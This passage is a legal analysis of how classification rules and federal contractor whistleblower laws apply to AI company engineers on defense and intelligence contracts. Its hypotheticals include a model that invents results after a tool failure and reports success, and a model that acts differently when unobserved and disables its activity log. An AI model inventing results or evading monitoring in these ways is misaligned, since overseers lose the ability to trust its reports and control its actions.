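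Nuclear weapons information is the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Department of Energy can classify privately generated information about weapon design even if its author never saw a government secret. If a commercial model produced a workable design detail, the company might have to protect that output even if all the training data was public. Under a narrower exception in patent law, the government can order that an invention described in a patent application be kept secret.

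Work done under a classified contract follows the contract's classification guidance instead. The agency must identify the specific elements that need protection. Staff can propose changes, but the agency has the final say. For example, guidance might classify a model's error rate in a targeting system as Secret but leave the model's name and architecture unclassified. A company that receives a classified contract without guidance must request it. When the contract ends, the company must return the government's material, but it may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects. The guidance still applies to those copies.

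A model fine-tuned on classified reports is a harder case. The reports' classification may carry over to the weights, which can retain passages that a user may later extract. A prudent security officer would protect the whole file at the level of the most sensitive report. If an agency instead commissions a version trained only on unclassified data, the weights may be produced for the government yet contain nothing secret, and only the guidance can determine whether they are classified.

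Whether a test result is secret can depend on who ran the test. On June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold for closer attention, and the government shares assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company could therefore publish its own finding that a model can break into a network while the government's score for the same model stayed secret. A cleared employee who had seen both could not let the government's score influence what she said publicly about the company's finding.

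### One dangerous behavior in three settings

Suppose an engineer discovers that when a software tool returns an error, her company's model sometimes invents the missing result and reports success. What she may say about this depends on where she found the fault and what else disclosing it would reveal.

| Where she found it | Uncleared colleagues | The public | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the commercial product | Yes, under company policy | Yes under classification rules, but the company may refuse | Yes under classification rules; the company's agreement may matter unless the law protects the report |
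| Only in a classified deployment | Only an account that the agency has confirmed is unclassified | The same account, if the agency and company approve its release | Classified details only to authorized recipients, by secure means |
| In the commercial product, but the context reveals a classified use | The fault, without the classified connection | The fault, if it reveals nothing by itself and the company agrees | The fault as in the first case; the connection only to authorized recipients |

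In the first case, she finds the fault during routine testing on the company's own computers. Her SF-312 does not cover it, and holding a clearance does not make her ordinary work classified. She can file a bug report and discuss the fault with the safety team. If she wants to publish, the company's confidentiality agreement restricts her, as does the DFARS clause if a defense contract contains it and the test related to that contract.

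In the second case, the fault appears only when the model processes sensor data for a combatant command. Within the company, she can discuss the details only with cleared colleagues who have a need to know. Members of Congress do not go through the ordinary clearance process, but they are not automatically entitled to details of every program, and congressional staff need clearances. She cannot send the details to a member or a staffer by ordinary email.

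Under Section 117.13, staff should put classified details in a separate addendum whenever possible if they are a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. She could still draft a sentence such as "the model sometimes invents results after a tool fails" and ask the contracting activity to confirm that it is unclassified. The company's safety team could then look for the fault in the commercial product without learning the mission, the sensor or the error rate. If the agency refuses, the people best able to repair the model may never hear of the problem.

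In the third and most awkward case, she reproduces the fault in the commercial product using public ship-tracking data, and she knows that a classified program relies on the model for the same task. The fault and the data are both unclassified, but the 2009 order allows agencies to classify a combination of unclassified facts if together they reveal a further connection that meets the usual standards for classification. She can report the fault, but she cannot tell colleagues why she considers it urgent or why she thought to test ship tracks.

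If even a bare report of the fault might expose the program, the employee should ask before filing it. A company that believes its own information may need classification must protect it as classified and submit it to the interested agency. The order gives the agency 30 days to decide. Until then, uncleared engineers might be unable to work on the fault, even if it also affects ordinary customers.

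### Limits on the promises

Government nondisclosure agreements must include a statement that preserves whistleblower rights. In the SF-312, this statement is in paragraphs 10 and 11, which ClearanceJobs (2013) reported were new that year and connected to a 2012 law that strengthened whistleblower protections. ODNI's *Standard Form 312* (2013) leaves intact existing rights to communicate with Congress and to report to an inspector general any lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It makes the relevant statutes and executive orders "controlling", so the government cannot use the form to take away rights they grant.

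The statement creates no right of its own, so if no statute protects a contractor's employee in a given situation, the SF-312 does not protect her either. If a statute allows a cleared employee to take a classified concern to an inspector general, the form does not prevent her from doing so, but she must still use a secure channel and report to someone with authorized access. The form never permits her to give classified information to a journalist, even if the information proves a crime.

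A different rule limits the company's own agreements. Since 2015, an appropriations provision that Congress must renew each year has denied federal contract money to organizations whose confidentiality agreements restrict staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to government investigators. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Scope of subpart* applies this provision to all agencies, including the Defense Department, which is exempt from some neighboring whistleblower sections.

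The resulting contract clause, FAR 52.203-19, forbids companies from requiring staff to sign or obey such agreements. Companies must also tell employees that any such restriction in an older agreement no longer applies. The clause protects reports about the performance of a government contract made to an investigative or law enforcement representative of a federal agency. It does not cover reports to Congress or the press, and it leaves the SF-312 and Form 4414 fully in force. The clause is narrower than the description in a U.S. House of Representatives fact sheet, which cites the 2024 version of the appropriations provision and calls it a bar on agreements that prohibit "employee whistleblowing". The provision names contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, so it is doubtful that it applies to other transaction agreements.

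Two other laws limit what a company can demand. Employees of defense contractors cannot sign away their rights under the whistleblower statute that covers them, and the House fact sheet lists members of Congress and representatives of its committees among those to whom the statute lets them report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer could rely on that act to show an investigator the company's internal test results, but not classified ones.

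None of these limits gives a cleared employee a general right to warn the public. If a model is dangerous but the company has performed its contract honestly and broken no law, FAR 52.203-19 does not stop the company from enforcing its confidentiality agreement against her for publishing internal test results.

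## How the contractor whistleblower statutes work

An engineer who may not warn the public can still report a concern to certain officials, and two federal statutes forbid her employer to punish her for it. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers defense contractors, and section 4712 of title 41 covers most other agencies' contractors. Both apply to cleared and uncleared staff. A report counts as a protected disclosure only if the statute lists both its subject and its recipient. Reprisal means dismissing, demoting or otherwise discriminating against an employee because of a protected disclosure.

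### Employees and subjects covered

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code protects employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees, subgrantees and personal services contractors. An AI developer that supplies its model through Palantir could be a subcontractor, so its staff could be protected even if the developer held no defense contract itself. The section does not require the employee to work on the contract, so an uncleared safety researcher elsewhere in the company could also qualify. But it excludes disclosures tied to work for intelligence agencies, and an "other transaction" agreement may not count as a contract.

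The employee must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of these:

- gross mismanagement of a Defense Department contract or grant
- a gross waste of the department's funds
- an abuse of authority relating to a department contract or grant
- a violation of law, rule or regulation related to a department contract or grant, including the competition for a contract
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

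The last item does not have to relate to a contract, so it could cover a hazard in a company's commercial product. Congress added it in 2008, and before then the section covered only substantial violations of law related to a contract. The section defines abuse of authority as an arbitrary and capricious use of authority that is inconsistent with the department's mission or with successful performance of the contract. It does not define gross mismanagement.

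### The seven kinds of recipient

An employee has protection under section 4701 if she reports to any of the following:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog
- the Government Accountability Office
- a Defense Department employee responsible for overseeing or managing contracts (or a NASA employee, for NASA's contracts)
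- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

A 2013 amendment added company officials to the list. This matters because an engineer will often raise a problem at work before she thinks of going to the government. But not every colleague counts. A compliance officer clearly does, while a team leader with no responsibility for addressing misconduct may not. An AI company's safety team is a less clear case, because its job is to find faults in models, which are not necessarily misconduct. An engineer who has told only the safety team would be wise to send the same report to compliance.

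The list of recipients does not include journalists, the public, outside safety researchers, advocacy groups or other AI companies. It includes representatives of congressional committees but not aides in a member of Congress's personal office. Giving evidence in a court or administrative proceeding about waste, fraud or abuse on a defense contract counts as a protected disclosure.

### Contractors of other agencies

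Section 4712 began as a pilot program in 2013 and became permanent in 2016. Its text, in PolicyRisk's *Enhancement of Contractor Protection From Reprisal for Disclosure of Certain Information*, covers nearly the same subjects and recipients of disclosures as section 4701 but refers to federal contracts and grants generally. An employee complains to the inspector general of the agency involved. The Federal Acquisition Regulation rules that implement section 4712 do not apply to the Defense Department, NASA or the Coast Guard, whose contractors come under section 4701.

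One company can fall under both statutes. An engineer who reports fraud on a Defense Department contract would rely on section 4701, while a colleague who reports fraud on a Department of Energy contract to test models for nuclear knowledge would rely on section 4712. The Department of Energy (2025) also runs its own program for contractors' employees, which the colleague may be able to use. It covers substantial and specific dangers to employees as well as to the public.

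The procedures differ in one small way. Since December 2024, section 4701 has required the agency head to notify the employee in writing of the decision on her complaint and of any later change to that decision. Section 4712 has no such requirement. Section 4701's wording has not changed since then, according to the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees*, last checked for updates on November 11, 2026.

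### Proving reprisal

Both statutes use the burden of proof in section 1221(e) of title 5, which is part of the law for federal employees. The employee first has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in what the company did to her. It need not have been the main reason. She can use circumstantial evidence. In a federal employee's case, the D.C. Circuit (2021) gave the example of an official who acts soon after learning of the disclosure.

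The company can still win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the employee's, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), which also concerned a federal employee, lists factors for judging this defense: the strength of the employer's evidence, any motive to retaliate, and how the employer treats similar employees who are not whistleblowers.

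An AI evaluator could easily face a situation like the one in the Tenth Circuit's *Casias v. Raytheon Company* (2022). Bruce Casias oversaw independent testing of Raytheon's GPS project for the Air Force, which was far behind schedule and more than a billion dollars over budget. In November 2015, a superior told him to mark all incomplete tasks as complete. Casias questioned the order but obeyed it, sent the data to the Air Force, and immediately reported this to Raytheon's leadership. The following May, the company moved him from a job managing dozens of people to one managing two.

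Raytheon argued that this was a reassignment, because his title, salary and benefits had not changed. The court held that a loss of responsibilities can be enough when it also damages the employee's reputation and job prospects. Under that reasoning, an AI company could commit reprisal by moving a researcher from its evaluation team to a minor product at the same pay.

The jury found that Raytheon had not proved it would have demoted Casias anyway. The appeals court upheld $1 million for noneconomic harm, including emotional distress and damage to his reputation. The trial judge had struck $43,000 in back pay because the demotion itself had cost him no wages. The appeals court's ruling is not binding precedent, though other courts may find it persuasive.

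Raytheon also claimed that it had demoted Casias for carrying out the improper order. The court agreed that the statute would not forbid a demotion for that reason, since it protects employees for reporting misconduct and not for taking part in it, but held that the jury was entitled to disbelieve the company. An engineer who alters results and then reports it therefore gives her employer a defense that it would not have if she had refused.

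### Remedies and the ban on waiver

The head of the agency decides the case after the inspector general investigates. The agency head can order the company to end the reprisal, reinstate the employee with back pay and other compensatory damages, and pay her legal costs. If the company disobeys, the agency must sue to enforce the order, and the court can add exemplary damages, which punish the company. The company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but it must obey the order in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

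If the agency denies relief or takes too long, the employee can sue the company in a federal district court, where either side may ask for a jury. The court considers the case afresh, but the inspector general's findings and the agency's denial are admissible as evidence, so a weak investigation can hurt the employee's case at trial.

An employee who sues under these statutes should usually sue her own employer. In *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC* (reproduced on FindLaw), a trainer who worked for a company several steps down a chain of subcontracts sued the prime contractor under section 4712 after one of its managers told him he was off the project. The judge rejected his argument that a contractor's employee can sue any other contractor, but let the case continue because the prime contractor had not shown that his claim fell outside the statute. If Palantir removed a subcontractor's engineer from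 a project, she might have a claim against Palantir only if it had the kind of authority over her that an employer has.

Employees cannot waive their rights and remedies under either statute through "any agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment". The Fifth Circuit nevertheless held in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer, Inc.* (2020) that this wording, which is the same in both statutes, does not prevent a company from enforcing an arbitration agreement. James Robertson alleged that his employer had fired him for reporting bribery of government officials. The court reasoned that a jury trial is one way to vindicate the statutory rights, not a right or remedy the statute creates.

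The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2022) argued to the Supreme Court that the Fifth Circuit's decision was wrong. The statute lets employees sue once they have exhausted their administrative "remedies". The department reasoned that "remedies" must include procedures, because a person cannot exhaust a payment, so the ban on waiving remedies should protect the procedure of going to court. The department still advised the justices not to take the case, partly because no other appeals court had disagreed with the Fifth Circuit. S. 874, a bill introduced in Congress (2025), would expressly bar such arbitration agreements. The Fifth Circuit's decision does not bind federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, so an employee there could still argue for the department's reading.

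### Reprisals that an official requests

A company that retaliates against a whistleblower at a Defense Department official's request is still liable, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" and the official has authority to make it. Suppose a Defense Department program manager writes that he would rather not work with an engineer who has complained to the inspector general, and the company drops her from the project. The company could not rely on this exception because it had a choice.

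The result would probably be different if an authorized official ordered the company in writing to remove her from the project. The company could defend the removal, but it would have difficulty defending a dismissal that the official had not ordered. The statute does not define "nondiscretionary directive", so the parties could dispute whether a strongly worded recommendation or a hint that the contract might not be renewed qualifies as one.

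The exception could leave an employee with little remedy under section 4701, because she can sue the contractor under that section but not the department official. The agency head can consider disciplining the official, but that would not compensate her.

### The calendar for a complaint

An employee must complain to the inspector general within three years of the reprisal. If the company demoted her on June 1, 2026, she has until June 1, 2029. The table shows the deadlines that follow if she files on March 1, 2027, assuming she does not agree to an extension and the agency does not issue an order.

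| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | She files the complaint |
| August 28, 2027 | The inspector general's report is due, after 180 days |
| September 27, 2027 | She can sue, after 210 days |
| September 27, 2029 | Her two years to sue end |

A cautious lawyer might wait until September 28, 2027, to sue, because the agency could still issue an order on the 210th day. If the agency denies relief earlier, the employee can sue immediately, but the two-year period for suing also starts earlier. She can agree to give the inspector general up to 180 more days. A full extension would move the report's deadline to February 24, 2028, and the earliest date for a lawsuit to March 25.

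The inspector general can close a complaint without a full investigation if it is frivolous, does not allege a prohibited reprisal, or has already been addressed in another proceeding that the employee started. The office must generally keep the employee's information confidential, but it can disclose what the investigation requires. If it completes an investigation, it sends the report to both the employee and the company.

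An employee can lose a case by waiting for the report or by splitting claims between lawsuits. HCAMag's *Court tosses bid to force EPA whistleblower report against federal contractor* (2026) describes how Floret Ikome, who worked for an Environmental Protection Agency contractor, agreed to an extension and cooperated with investigators for nearly two years after it expired, but no report came. He sued on the last permitted day, but a court dismissed the claim because he could have raised it in an earlier discrimination suit over the same firing. He then asked another court to make the inspector general issue the report. Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed that case too in May 2026 (*Ikome v. O'Donnell*, 2026). Once the inspector general's deadline has passed, the employee's remedy is to sue the company.

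### Which AI safety concerns qualify

Neither statute mentions AI, so a concern about a model has to fit one of the listed subjects. Suppose a defense contract requires a person to review every target that a model recommends, but the company quietly stops the reviews to save time and an engineer reports it. Breaking a contract does not necessarily break a law, rule or regulation. The engineer's report would be stronger if the contract term implemented a regulation, or if the company billed the government as though it had done the reviews, which could be fraud.

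She might also call the change gross mismanagement, but the Federal Circuit has explained that a policy disagreement qualifies only if reasonable people could not debate whether the policy was legitimate. If the government broke the agreement, perhaps by using the model for surveillance that the agreement excluded, she could report an abuse of authority, or a violation of law if the surveillance was illegal.

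A falsified evaluation is the easiest of these concerns to fit into the statute. A company that knowingly gives the Defense Department false test results for a contract has probably broken federal law. Casias won on similar facts, but Raytheon's appeal on liability disputed only the demotion and its cause. The court therefore did not have to examine whether the statute protects reports of false test data. If the company put a false safety score on its public website, with no connection to a government contract, the engineer would probably have to show a danger to public health or safety.

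*Chambers* is the most useful guide to that category. Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that her force had too few officers to protect the public, and her agency dismissed her. The court protected her statement that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, because the harm had already happened and she had identified its cause. The court did not protect her disclosure of her budget request for the next year, which described no danger by itself.

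The court decides whether a danger is substantial and specific by considering how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and how serious it would be. Likelihood and timing bear on whether the danger is specific, and seriousness on whether it is substantial. A harm that could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. A warning can qualify even if it involves a disagreement over policy. The employee does not have to be right, as long as a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts available to her could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

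A warning can be protected before anyone has been injured. The court cited an earlier decision that protected a body armor designer who had warned that soldiers would face mines far more powerful than those he had been told to design for. In another case, an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to putting people without the right training in charge of safety. Her detailed account was enough to get her case heard, which requires less than winning it.

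These cases concern federal employees, and courts hearing contractors' cases need not follow them. Section 4701 expressly adopts the burden of proof from the federal employees' law, but not its definition of danger. Still, both laws use the phrase "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," so a judge would probably begin with *Chambers*. That case protected remarks to a newspaper, but a contractor's engineer who made the same remarks to the same reporter would have no protection under section 4701.

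A report that a model evades monitoring might or might not meet this test. An engineer who reports only that the model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved has described a tendency without showing whom it endangers. Her report would be much stronger if the model had disabled its activity log eleven times in a month on a system that routes medical supplies, and two shipments had gone to the wrong place. The body armor case would help her if nobody had been hurt but the company had tested its monitoring only on a weaker model than the one it deployed. If the company had also assured the government that the monitoring worked, she might be able to report a false statement without proving a danger.

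A general fear of catastrophe would probably fail. If a researcher tells a congressional committee that advanced AI may one day kill everyone, the danger she describes is substantial but not specific. The court counted Chambers's expertise in her favor when it judged whether her belief was reasonable, and an AI researcher's expertise could help in the same way. It would not make up for failing to say which system might cause the harm, how and when. She would have a better claim if she reported the evidence behind her fear, such as a failed safety test on a model that the company planned to deploy the following month.

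### Getting classified details to a recipient

Being on the statute's list does not give a person access to classified information. When Congress expanded section 4701 in 2013, it specified that the changes created no new right to disclose classified information, and section 4712 has the same limit. The usual rules on access, need-to-know and secure channels therefore still apply.

The simplest solution is to leave the classified details out. An engineer may be able to report that the company charged for a test it never ran, without naming the mission or the system. If she is not sure whether her draft is unclassified, she has to ask before sending it, and asking within the company could alert the people she is complaining about. She could instead contact the inspector general's office, say only that she has a classified concern about a defense contract, and ask for a cleared investigator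 and a secure way to deliver the details. She would need to be careful even with that message if the contract's existence were secret.

The Defense Department officials who oversee a classified contract usually have the necessary access. Inside the company, the compliance officer may have no clearance, and the facility security officer may be responsible for handling only security violations. The engineer could give the details to a cleared official who has a need-to-know, and send the compliance officer an unclassified note saying that she has reported misconduct. The note would help her prove later that the company knew about her disclosure.

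A cleared employee must keep classified details out of public court filings and cannot share them with her lawyer unless the government has authorized the lawyer to receive them.

An engineer who sends classified details to an inspector general by ordinary email gives the company a separate reason to discipline her. The company would have to prove that it would have punished the security violation even if she had reported nothing. If its records of past violations show that it gave other employees warnings for the same mistake but dismissed her, they would help her case.

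## Gaps for intelligence work and other transaction agreements

An engineer who reports serious misconduct to an official listed in section 4701 may still have no claim under that section. It excludes much of the work that contractors do for intelligence agencies. It also may not protect staff whose company signed an other transaction agreement, because it refers only to contracts and grants.

### Reports that section 4701 excludes

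The National Security Act lists the agencies and offices that make up the intelligence community and calls each one an element. Some elements are whole agencies, such as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), while others are parts of larger organizations, such as the Army's intelligence branch. Under subsection (e) of section 4701 in the U.S. Code, an employee of an element's contractor or subcontractor has no protection for a disclosure if it relates to an element's activity or if she discovered the information while providing services to an element. Section 4712 has its own intelligence exclusion, and the Defense Department's acquisition rule, *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, repeats the one in section 4701.

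Suppose an AI company works for both the NSA and an Army supply office. Section 4701 still protects an engineer on the supply project who reports false test results, even though her employer has an intelligence customer. A colleague posted to the NSA learns there that the company faked a safety test on its commercial model. Because he learned of it through his NSA work, section 4701 does not protect his report, even though the test has nothing to do with intelligence.

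If he later found the same false results in the company's ordinary files, he could argue that he discovered them again outside intelligence work. The company would reply that he knew where to look only because of his time at the NSA. The section does not resolve that dispute, so a dated record of where he found each document could be very important.

The exclusion applies only if the employer is a contractor or subcontractor of an intelligence community element. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, and if Anthropic supplied it under a contract or subcontract, the exclusion would cover Anthropic's staff. If a company gave the government a model for the classified cyber testing that the White House ordered in June 2026, without any contract for the work, the exclusion would not cover its staff. However, section 4701 would apply to them only if the company had some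 other defense contract.

It can be unclear whether the exclusion covers military cyber work. U.S. Cyber Command is a combatant command and not one of the listed elements, so an engineer who works for it is generally outside the exclusion. But the command has traditionally shared a commander and a headquarters with the NSA. If the engineer's employer also has an NSA contract and her report concerns a joint operation, the company could argue that the report relates to an NSA activity.

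### The alternative for intelligence contractors

Section 3234 of title 50 protects many of the people whom section 4701 leaves out. Congress enacted it in 2014 for intelligence agencies' own employees and extended it to contractors' staff in January 2018. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, as it stood in November 2019, let a contractor's employee report to:

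- the Director of National Intelligence, or an employee the director has designated
- the inspector general for the intelligence community as a whole
- whoever leads the contracting agency, or a person that leader has designated
- the contracting agency's inspector general
- a congressional intelligence committee or one of its members

This list is much narrower than section 4701's. It leaves out the Government Accountability Office, the Justice Department, courts, grand juries and company compliance officers. Members of Congress count only if they sit on an intelligence committee. An agency employee who manages the contract counts only if the agency head or the director has designated that person to receive such reports.

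Section 3234 covers largely the same subjects as section 4701, but it also includes violations of federal laws, rules or regulations that don't relate to a contract. An engineer who reasonably believed that an agency was using her company's model to search Americans' messages illegally would not have to connect the search to the contract's terms.

Section 3234 protects only "lawful" disclosures, a condition that section 4701 does not state. An engineer who sends classified details to an inspector general by ordinary email could lose section 3234's protection altogether, because the company could argue that her disclosure was not lawful.

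The ban applies to people at the contractor who have authority to take, direct, recommend or approve a personnel action. Personnel actions include dismissals, poor performance evaluations, pay decisions and significant changes in duties, so a manager could violate the ban by moving a researcher to trivial work at the same salary. A manager who acts at an agency official's request still violates it, with the same exception for nondiscretionary directives as in section 4701. In the 2019 text, the separate ban on agency officials protects only the intelligence agencies' own employees, so an official who pressed a contractor to punish someone would not violate that ban.

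The 2019 text is weakest on enforcement, providing only that the President "shall provide for the enforcement of this section". It sets no deadline for an investigation, does not specify who can order the company to rehire the employee and, unlike section 4701, gives her no right to sue. An engineer who lost her job would depend on whatever procedure the executive branch had created.

Congress appears to have widened section 3234 since then. PolicyRisk's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* summarizes the April 2026 version as also covering threats of punishment and reports to "supervisors up the chain", neither of which appears in the 2019 text. An employee's report to her own supervisor may now count, while a report to a compliance officer outside that chain may not. The safest course is to send the same report to the contracting agency's inspector general. Anyone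 bringing a claim should work from the current wording, since Congress may have changed the enforcement provisions too.

### Agencies between the two laws

Some intelligence contractors may have no protection under either law, because section 3234 covers fewer agencies than section 4701 excludes. In the U.S. Code as of May 22, 2026, section 3234 applies to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Reconnaissance Office. It can also apply to any other agency or unit if the President has determined that its principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It does not cover the FBI.

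The National Security Act's list also includes the armed services' intelligence branches and intelligence offices in departments such as Energy and the Treasury. Section 4701's exclusion applies to an engineer who helps the Army's intelligence branch sort drone footage, but section 3234 protects her only if the President has made the necessary determination. If a contractor works with the FBI's intelligence staff, section 4712 excludes the disclosure, and section 3234 does not protect it either.

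### The legal form of the AI agreements

Congress created other transaction authority for NASA in 1958. The lawyer who drafted it later called the term a "catchall phrase", meant to cover arrangements that did not fit the usual categories, according to Castellano's *"Other Transactions" Are Government Contracts, and Why It Matters* (2019). The Defense Department first received similar authority in 1989, for advanced research. Vadiee and Garland explain in *The Federal Government's "Other Transaction" Authority* (2018) that such agreements free companies from many rules on accounting, competition and intellectual property. Congress hoped this would attract technology firms that had avoided defense work.

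The Defense Department announced OpenAI's June 2025 award as an other transaction agreement, and the July awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI reportedly took the same form. The legal form of the 2026 classified agreements is less certain. The department could have modified the earlier agreements, signed new other transaction agreements or used ordinary contracts. A spokesperson said in May that some companies were already on contract, but people use that phrase for all three.

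### Does section 4701 cover them?

*Exploring Other Transactions* (Evans, 2024), a set of slides by Tyler Evans of the law firm Steptoe, lists "basic whistleblower protections" among the requirements that do not apply to other transaction agreements. It lists restrictions on confidentiality agreements among those that are "likely" inapplicable. The slides give no reasons for either judgment.

Section 4701 defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency" and does not mention other transactions. The law that gives the Defense Department its research authority describes them as "transactions (other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants)". A company could argue that Congress distinguished these agreements from contracts in that law and then chose to protect only the staff of contractors and grantees in section 4701.

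The best contrary argument is that an other transaction agreement is a contract in the ordinary sense. Both sides make enforceable promises, and Castellano notes that the Defense Department's 2018 guide called these agreements "legally valid contracts". In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court relied on the ordinary meaning of "contract" when it held that an agency's order to a supplier was one. Castellano also cites a 2017 breach case in which the Court of Federal Claims treated an other transaction as a contract without discussing whether it was one. An employee could add that section 4701 refers to "a contract awarded by the head of an agency" rather than to a procurement contract.

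She could also argue from the statute's purpose. False test results waste public money and endanger soldiers under either kind of agreement. Congress removed accounting and competition rules because they kept companies away, but a ban on punishing whistleblowers places very little burden on an honest company.

Castellano's article helps an employee less than its title suggests. It addresses whether the parties can enforce other transaction agreements, and it expressly excludes the laws against fraud, waste and abuse. Castellano also accepts that when a statute lists contracts beside grants and cooperative agreements, "contract" almost always means a procurement contract. A grant is usually a contract in the ordinary sense, so listing it separately would otherwise be redundant. Section 4701 pairs contracts with grants throughout, so a company could use that reasoning against an employee.

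No published ruling, official guide or AI company agreement appears to settle the question. The company has the stronger textual argument, though a court could reasonably decide for the employee. The uncertainty could also hurt her before she reaches court. An inspector general need not investigate a complaint that fails to allege a violation of section 4701, so an office that reads that section narrowly could close her case.

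### Other ways to obtain protection

An employee who works only on an other transaction agreement may still be protected if her employer also holds a defense contract, because section 4701 does not require her to work on the contract that makes her company a contractor. For example, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the department's cloud contract. A Google engineer who does no work on it may qualify if the legal entity that employs her is a contractor or subcontractor on it.

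The subject of her report would then matter more than usual. She could report a gross waste of Defense Department money or a danger to public health or safety, since neither has to relate to a contract. But gross mismanagement must concern "a Department of Defense contract or grant", so the company could still argue that mismanagement of the other transaction agreement does not count. Employees of a developer with no other defense contract or subcontract would not have this second route.

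The parties could also write protection into the agreement. Vadiee and Garland observe that procurement clauses often appear in other transaction agreements because the officials who draft the agreements trained under the procurement system. They advise companies to negotiate to remove clauses that are not mandatory. A clause requiring the company to follow section 4701 would be good evidence that both sides regarded it as covered. But the clause might not let the employee sue, because she is not a party to the agreement and the parties cannot give a court jurisdiction that Congress withheld.

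The form of the agreement matters least for fraud. The False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money, applies to other transaction agreements, as Vadiee and Garland explain. Each invoice counts as a separate claim, and the company can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties. The act also has its own ban on retaliation, which lets an employee sue without first complaining to an inspector general. An engineer fired for trying to stop her company from billing for a safety test it never ran could therefore have a retaliation claim even if section 4701 does not apply. The act would not help her if she had instead been fired for warning about a dangerous model that the company had described honestly.

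### The same report under four agreements

The table leaves out the False Claims Act, which could be relevant if a company dismisses an engineer for telling its compliance officer that the company gave the government false safety results.

| Her work | Law that may protect her | Does a report to compliance count? | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense procurement contract | Section 4701 | Yes | Complain to the inspector general, then sue if the agency denies relief or takes too long |
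| Defense other transaction agreement | Section 4701, if the agreement counts as a contract | Yes, if the section applies | The same, but the company can dispute coverage from the start |
| Contract with the NSA or CIA | Section 3234 | Not under the 2019 text | Use the procedure the executive branch provides |
| Subcontract under a cleared partner | Depends on the partner's customer and agreement | Depends on which law applies | Depends on which law applies |

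In the last case, the engineer may not know enough to choose. Claude first became operational in classified systems through Palantir and Amazon, in an arrangement that served both intelligence and defense agencies. An employee of the developer who handled a fault report from that system would need to know which agency sent it and what kind of agreement that agency had with the partner. Either fact could be classified, or the partner might not share it.

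Her employer could also deny that it was a subcontractor. Section 4701 defines "contractor" but not "subcontractor", and a company that only licensed a commercial model to Palantir might call itself an ordinary supplier. Her position would be stronger if the company had modified the model for the government or provided engineers to support it. If she did not know which law applied, she could report to the inspector general of the agency that used the system, because both statutes list that official among those who can receive reports.

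### The bill to remove the intelligence exclusion

On April 29, 2026, the Senate passed S. 874, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), by unanimous consent. The bill would delete the intelligence exclusions from sections 4701 and 4712. An NSA contractor's employee could then report to a compliance officer and sue her employer, though she would still have to follow the rules on classified information.

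The bill is awkwardly worded. It protects contractors and their staff, "including" an element of the intelligence community, which reads as if the NSA were a contractor. The sponsors presumably meant to cover people who work for companies that serve such agencies. The deletion of the exclusions would achieve that without the extra words.

The bill would also protect an employee who refuses an order that would require her to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract. Section 4701 now protects disclosures, so an engineer who refuses to mark an unfinished test as complete may have no claim until she reports the order. Senator Gary Peters, the bill's sponsor, told the Senate that it would protect employees who refuse to do something "they believe is illegal", according to the Congressional Record (2026). The bill's text is narrower, since it refers to an order that "would require"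 a violation and does not mention the employee's belief. An engineer who refused a lawful order because she honestly but wrongly believed it was illegal might therefore lose.

The bill would end the exception for nondiscretionary directives, which gives contractors a defense when an official orders a reprisal. It does this by declaring that no executive branch official has authority to request one. If an official made such a request anyway, the agency head could propose discipline for that official, but the employee would still have no claim against the official for damages.

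The bill does not mention other transaction agreements. It would keep section 4701's definition of "contract" and its references to contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees. But it uses the broader phrase "contractual agreement" for people who perform personal services. A company could argue that Congress knew how to reach beyond ordinary contracts and chose to do so only for those people. If the bill became law unchanged, it could close the gap for intelligence work but slightly increase the doubt about whether section 4701 covers the AI awards.

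S. 874 also contained what looks like a numbering error. It would replace paragraph (c)(7) of section 4701 with a new ban on waiving rights. But since Congress added a notice requirement to the section in December 2024, the existing ban has been in paragraph (c)(8), and (c)(7) has set the burden of proof. S. 874 would therefore remove the burden of proof that favors employees. On May 21 the Senate passed a nearly identical bill, S. 4631, that replaces paragraph (c)(8) instead (its text is in the Congressional Record).

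| Bill | Progress by December 1, 2026 | Intelligence exclusions | Burden of proof in section 4701 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 874 | Passed the Senate on April 29; held in the House from May 4 | Deleted | Deleted, apparently by mistake |
| S. 4631 | Passed the Senate on May 21; House vote postponed on November 30 | Deleted in the Senate's text | Kept |
| H.R. 5578 | Passed the House on July 20 | Kept | Kept |

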